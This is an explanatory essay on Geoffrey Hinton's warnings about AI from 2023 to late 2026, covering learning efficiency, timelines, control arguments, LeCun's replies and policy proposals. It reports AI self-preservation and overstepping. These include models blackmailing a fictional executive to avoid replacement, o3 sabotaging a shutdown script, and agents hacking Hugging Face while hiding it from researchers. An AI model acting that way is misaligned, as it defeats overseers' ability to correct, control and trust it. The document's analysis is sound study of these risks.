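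and one exchange carries as many bits as ten billion sentences. Somebody who spoke one sentence every five seconds, without sleeping, would need about 1,600 years to say them.

This compares how much the two channels can carry, and the amount of knowledge that gets through is much smaller. Many of the changes that different copies propose will overlap, and some are noise. But if only one bit in 10,000 were useful, sharing weights would still convey a million times as much as a sentence. Hinton's figures for the advantage vary, though either is large enough for his argument. He put it at "millions of times" in the abstract of his 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, and has said billions elsewhere.

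Hinton also compared the sizes of brains and models. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. In May 2023 he put the models behind ChatGPT at between 500 billion and a trillion, or 100 to 200 times fewer. Yet he thought GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, and at the conference two days after the Times article he said a thousand times as much. A model with a thousand times the knowledge and a hundredth of the connections would hold 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection as a brain. Nobody can measure common knowledge that precisely, but it is hard to dispute that models hold more plain facts per connection. On the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, in a passage that Digital Scholarship quotes, he said this suggested that a chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

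### Whether digital systems really learn better

That inference is the weakest step, because it leaves out how much text the models are trained on. A person who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute gets through about 770 million words in 70 years. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion word fragments, or very roughly 600 billion words, which is nearly 800 times as much. If a model trained on 800 times as much text as a person reads holds about 1,000 times as much knowledge, the extra text can explain most of the difference without a better learning method.

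Language models still fit an impressive amount of knowledge into few connections, but brains have had little reason to use fewer. Seventy years is about 2.2 billion seconds, so a person has some 45,000 connections for every second of life. A language model has far fewer connections and far more examples to learn from. Measuring knowledge per connection therefore favours the model, while measuring learning per example favours the person. Yann LeCun, for example, told The New Yorker that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars had taken "hundreds of thousands of hours of training" and a great deal of engineering.

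Weight sharing doesn't resolve this objection. It lets 10,000 copies read in one day what a single copy would need 27 years to read, but together they still have to read all of it, and no copy learns more from a page than it would alone.

Hinton replied, Hamilton reports, that neural networks were no longer slow learners, because a system like GPT-4 learns new things very quickly once its main training is done. A professional physicist likewise takes in a new experimental result faster than a school pupil does. One could say the same of LeCun's teenager, who has had 16 years of practice at seeing and moving before the first driving lesson.

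Some evidence supported this reply. When a model picks up a new task from a few examples in the user's request, researchers call it "in-context learning." In February 2023, MIT News reported experiments by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues using artificial data that the models could not have seen. The models still learned from a few examples, and the researchers suspected that the models contained smaller models and trained them on the spot.

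But in-context learning does not change a model's weights, as speakers at a conference that summer repeatedly pointed out, according to *Report on the large language model meeting at Berkeley* (2023). A model loses what it learns this way when the conversation ends, unless somebody saves the text, and the other copies never receive it. So the two advantages that Hinton described, quick learning and sharing between copies, belonged to different processes. Copies could share through their weights only what they learned in training, which was slow and needed enormous amounts of data. At the conference in May, Hinton said that whenever one model learns anything, "all the others know it". This was a fair description of training, but not of chatbots in use at the time.

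A finding from that September narrows the gap somewhat. Programmers who were further training existing models noticed that the error dropped suddenly, in one case from 0.8 to 0.5. *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (2023) considers the explanation that the models had learned to recognise a piece of text after seeing it only once or twice. In this case the weights did change, but recognising a text is much less than understanding what it teaches.

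In 2023, Hinton had not shown that digital systems have a better learning algorithm than the brain, and he usually hedged the claim with "maybe" or "probably". His larger worry didn't depend on this claim, because a machine that learns less than a person from each page could still become far more capable if it can read nearly everything and retain it indefinitely.

### The new timeline, and control

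This also explains why his estimate moved so far. While Hinton thought machines had to become more like brains, human-level AI seemed to depend on discoveries whose timing nobody could predict. In April 2022 he still said the field needed more ideas as important as the transformer. But if the existing design was already good enough, models mainly needed to be larger, and companies were enlarging them as fast as they could. TIME calculated in 2023 that, at the rate models were growing, they might have 100 trillion connections, as many as a human brain, in less than five years.

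Hinton's accounts of his old estimate differ slightly. In March he said it had been 20 to 50 years, and in the Times he said "30 to 50 years or even longer". No earlier statement of his gives either range. He had said "no sooner than 2070" in 2015 and "between 10 and 100 years" in 2018, so he was probably reconstructing a vague expectation. He also switched between "general purpose AI" and AI that is smarter than people, which might arrive later. His new estimate was 20 years or less in March and five to 20 years (2028 to 2043) soon after he left Google. He has roughly kept to the second range. According to PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*, he told CBS 4 to 19 years (2029 to 2044) in April 2025, though he now saw "a good chance" of 10 years or less.

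Hinton's argument about control hardly changed. In May 2023 he asked, as he had in 2015, how many examples anyone knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Joshua Rothman, who profiled him for the New Yorker, asked why he had not been frightened decades earlier. By Rothman's account on WNYC, Hinton answered that he had thought there was plenty of time to sort the problem out. He called himself "a latecomer to worrying about the risks".

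The comparison with mortal computers added to his old doubt about whether people could control digital systems, because destroying the computer does not erase what a system has learned if somebody has stored its weights. Even so, he sounded slightly less gloomy about control than in 2015, when he had put himself in the "hopeless" camp. He told his Edinburgh interviewer in 2024 that keeping control was the most urgent problem in AI, and that a solution was "improbable, but maybe possible".

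## His warnings from May 2023 to late 2026, and the replies to them

Hinton said that after he announced he had left Google, he was getting a request to talk every two minutes. Fortune (2023) reported that he would share his views with Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and the White House, but that he was "not optimistic" that anybody could do much about the threat.

His best-known warning since then is that AI might escape human control. He also warns that people will misuse it, and that it will take jobs and widen inequality. Only the warning about control depends on machines acting against people's wishes, and his critics dispute it most. News reports often mix these warnings up.

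### Why a machine might take control

Hinton starts with an example of ordinary planning. Someone in Toronto who wants to go to Europe has to get to an airport first, so reaching the airport becomes a subgoal. An AI system that carries out long tasks also has to work out subgoals, and whoever set the task won't have foreseen all of them. Some subgoals help with nearly any task, such as getting more control, for example over money or computers. Staying switched on is another, because a system can't finish a job once it's shut down. Hinton concludes that a capable system might seek control and resist shutdown even if nobody wanted it to and it had no ill will. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008, and Bostrom later called the pattern "instrumental convergence".

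More intelligence might remove some of the danger. In a September 2026 interview that Ma (2026) describes in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one would decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world. But he thought that even a benevolent superintelligence, an AI much more capable than people at nearly everything, would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

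Hinton expects a rogue AI to talk people out of switching it off, as Hogg reported in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* (2023). He told *60 Minutes* that it would be persuasive because it would have learned from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. His argument relies on his 2015 claim that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones.

Some steps of the argument are stronger than others. A system with a large, open-ended goal has much more to gain from control than one that only has to translate a letter. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so how far one could get by persuasion is a guess.

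### LeCun's reply, and how models behave

Yann LeCun, who once worked in Hinton's laboratory and shared the Turing Award with him, thinks people who fear an AI takeover are generalising from themselves. He argues that humans want to survive and dominate because those drives helped the social primates they descend from, and that nobody has to build such drives into a machine. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in Scientific American in 2019 that intelligence does not produce a drive for domination any more than horns do.

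This is a good answer to science fiction films, but in Hinton's argument the system seeks control only as a means to its task. To that, LeCun replies that designers will add guardrails, built-in objectives that limit what a system may do to complete a task, and will improve them gradually, as engineers did with jet engines. The disagreement is then about whether guardrails would still work in a system more capable than the people who designed the guardrails, and whether there would be time to correct early mistakes.

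LeCun thought there was plenty of time. In May 2024 he wrote on X that researchers needed at least the beginnings of a design for something smarter than a house cat before anybody urgently worked out how to control AI much smarter than people. He mostly meant understanding of the physical world, where cats may still be ahead, but an AI doesn't need that understanding to break into a computer.

Hinton replied to him in July 2025 that language models had already tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down, according to dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). Hinton was probably thinking of Anthropic's recent tests, in which a model had access to the email of a fictional company. The messages showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, where the company's plans also conflicted with the model's assigned goal, Claude Opus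 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Blackmail almost disappeared when the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat of replacement.

Many models still resorted to blackmail when the replacement would have pursued the same goal. The subgoal argument doesn't predict this, since the job would have been done anyway, and it looks more like plain self-preservation. The models may have picked up this behavior from human writing, which is full of characters who fight to stay alive, including fictional AIs. If so, LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't in itself produce a drive for self-preservation, but training may still do so. However, these situations were contrived and left the models few other options.

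Shutdown tests have also given mixed results. In 2025 the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs so that it could continue with some maths problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind then clarified the instructions, telling the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing. The sabotage stopped, so at least some of the apparent resistance was confusion about which instruction took priority.

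The events of 2026 are harder to dismiss. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their task was to exploit a software flaw, but Hinton pointed out that they had also worked out how to collaborate and had hidden what they did from the human researchers. Ma reports that in September OpenAI disclosed more hacks, some of which took place after it had added safeguards. In *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), Hinton says that a few years earlier people had found the idea of agents going rogue and communicating among themselves far-fetched, but now "it's all happened".

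This fits Hinton's argument well. The agents broke out of their limits and concealed it while doing an assigned task, without needing any urge to dominate people. It also counts against the idea that companies will fix guardrails as they go, although LeCun has long said that language models are the wrong design for safe AI. But the agents' task was to hack, people did find out, and breaking into a company is far short of taking over the world.

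### Misuse, jobs and present harms

Hinton warns that people could misuse AI even if it never rebels. His standard example is still Putin, who could give an AI nefarious goals. Hinton has added cyberattacks and engineered viruses to his examples. In 2018 he ranked such viruses above AI as a danger. He now treats them partly as a danger from AI, because it could make them easier to design.

He has become gloomier about jobs. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*, reports his view that tech companies will earn their money back only if AI replaces human labour. But companies can also sell tools that make workers more productive, which is roughly how AI has affected radiologists, though many investors may expect replacement. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*, from November 2026, quotes him on "a huge gap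 between rich and poor" and the danger of "society being torn apart".

Some researchers object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, surveillance and false information. In May 2023 CNN asked Hinton about Timnit Gebru, who had lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. He said the concerns of such critics weren't "as existentially serious" as machines taking over. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a former organiser of protests at Google, said he hadn't shown up when younger colleagues were risking their careers. Her complaint about his record seems fair, but it doesn't affect whether he is right about the risk of machines taking over.

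The claim about attention is partly testable. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about existential risk became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. The objection is more plausible when applied to how legislators spend their time and who gets research money, which the experiments couldn't measure.

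### How likely he thinks it is

Hinton at first usually put the chance of a catastrophe at about 10%. In December 2024 he told BBC Radio 4 that AI had a 10 to 20% chance of causing human extinction within three decades. He replied "If anything" when the programme's guest editor, Sajid Javid, remarked that the estimate was going up.

His opinion may not have changed much. In a question session that June, he had said that he actually thought the risk was above 50%, and that the 10 to 20% figure allowed for people he knew who thought it was lower. The previous month he had given even odds that people would have to deal with an AI trying to take over in five to 20 years, a forecast that includes failed attempts.

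In July 2025 he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%, dig.watch reports. An Anthropic researcher later resigned and warned of a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everybody within a decade. Just afterwards, on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026, Hinton said that 10% was not unreasonable and 1% would be silly, but that nobody knew how to make a proper estimate, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng). He has called such numbers "gut feelings".

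The percentages have stayed in the same range while the period they cover has shortened. If the risk were spread evenly over time, 15% in 30 years would be about 0.5% a year, and 10% in ten years would be about 1%. But these estimates are gut feelings, too imprecise for much arithmetic, and Hinton doesn't always mean the same event. On *Newsnight* he said he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. In 2023 he used "30 to 50 years" for the arrival of AI smarter than people, so he may have meant that again.

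In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that his estimate of 10 to 20% was "not grounded on science". The first claim is false, because Hinton was right about translation, though he was wrong about radiologists. Hinton more or less agrees with the second. According to Constantin, he replied that he wasn't predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," he said.

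The bus comparison shows that a risk can be unacceptable even if it's unlikely. It doesn't help decide whether the chance is 10% or 0.1%, and it leaves out the benefits of the journey. It also makes the choice look easier than it is, since a person can avoid the risk of a bus by not boarding it, but can't avoid the risk from AI that other people build.

### What he has asked for

In March 2023 Hinton did not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He thought a pause was unrealistic because China would carry on if America stopped. That May he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which listed reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too, which was easy because it didn't require any action from them.

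California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and answer in court for certain very serious harms. Hinton publicly backed it in August 2024, calling it "a very sensible approach". LeCun opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that it regulated models based on their size rather than how risky their use was. Hinton has also said that companies should devote about a third of their computing power to safety research.

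In October 2025 he signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. This went well beyond what he had wanted in 2023, but it would not have affected the many uses of AI that he likes, such as designing drugs.

By September 2026 Hinton favoured something like the American system for approving medicines, in which a company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it. At present the public mostly finds out about a model's faults after its release. Hinton took part in a closed briefing for US senators that month and said afterwards that the comparison with medicines had been well received. But he conceded in an October podcast that the senators who came were those already worried about AI, according to *Hinton*, published by the Chinese site Huxiu. Testing also catches only the faults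 that testers know how to look for, and finding faults is harder when a system might hide them.

On 13 October he and about 400 other scientists asked in a letter for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack. The letter also called for breaches to be made public, as Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Hinton expects countries to cooperate eventually because none of them wants AI to replace people, but he is unsure whether they will do so in time.

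### Maternal instincts

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even after it had become more powerful than they were. He said that companies were trying to keep AI submissive, and that this wouldn't work once it was much smarter than people. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was that of a baby and its mother.

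In 2015 Hinton had mentioned a baby's control over its mother as an exception to his rule that control fails. Ten years later he turned the exception into a plan, in which people would be the babies and AI the mother. The plan gives up control in the ordinary sense, because a baby can make its mother get up at night but she decides nearly everything else.

He also answered the worry that a superintelligence might rewrite itself and remove the instinct. Most mothers wouldn't want to lose theirs, he said, because they don't want their children to die. Here the subgoal argument works in people's favour, since a system that cares about people has a reason to go on caring. But by the same reasoning, if the developers got the instinct slightly wrong, the system would also have a reason to protect the mistake.

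Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, thought a mother and baby was the wrong framing and wanted AI that preserves people's dignity and their ability to act for themselves. LeCun was surprisingly receptive. He called the idea a simplified version of what he had been saying for years, and named submission to humans and empathy as two of the guardrails he would build in. Hinton and LeCun agree that designers have to build concern for people into the system, but Hinton has given up on making AI submit to humans, and LeCun thinks the whole job is ordinary engineering.

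The proposal gave Hinton a good outcome to describe, which he had mostly lacked, but it doesn't seem to have made him much more hopeful, and his estimate of the risk didn't fall. Four months later he told CNN that he was "probably more worried" than when he left Google, because AI had got better at reasoning and at deceiving people.

### Autumn 2026

Speaking of the "alien beings" that he thinks people are creating, Hinton told The Guardian in October 2026, "We only have a couple of years to adapt." In a second interview with the newspaper, published on 3 November, he predicted, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, explains that Hinton was imagining an AI-powered attack on energy systems that would cause a huge power failure or bring down the world's financial system, not necessarily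 a nuclear accident. Hinton thought people could recover from it, and that it might frighten world leaders, "other than Trump", into acting.

This forecast has a deadline that most people will live to see, the end of 2027, unlike his figures for extinction. No attack on that scale had happened by early December 2026. If one does happen, it won't necessarily support his argument about control, because he acknowledged that people might direct it.

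In the same interview he said humanity might have been better off never developing AI. He was judging the technology more than his own part in it, though the remark resembles the regret he expressed in May 2023 and had dropped by that November. He also said he wasn't a "doomer", and TechRadar reports that he thought there was still time.

How much time there is depends partly on whether AI can improve itself. After interviewing him later in November, Siobhan Kennedy of Channel 4 News reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) that he thinks AI is close to developing its own successors without human help. Each version could then build a better one, and people might have very little time to test any of them. Hinton has some experience of the early stages. He told the October podcast that he had discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm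 with GPT, which designed an experiment, ran the code and gave him results within minutes. The work would once have taken about a week. But he had chosen the problem and had to judge what the results meant, so this was still far from research without people.

Kennedy puts Hinton in what she calls the "slow it down, fast" camp, but the label only partly fits. He wasn't convinced by Anthropic's argument that it should press on in case China gets there first. In September, when leading companies backed a slowdown, he called it better than nothing but not enough. Yet he also said that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. In the October podcast he said that nobody could really stop AI and that its benefits were too great to refuse. He seems to want useful AI to keep developing but superintelligence to wait until somebody knows how to make it safe. That is harder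 to put into practice because the companies are trying to reach superintelligence by improving the same models that people already use.

Kennedy asked him whether AI might exterminate humanity. "I think there is a significant chance of that," he said. He thought people could still do a lot to prevent it, but were putting far too little effort into working out how to "share the planet" with a superintelligence.
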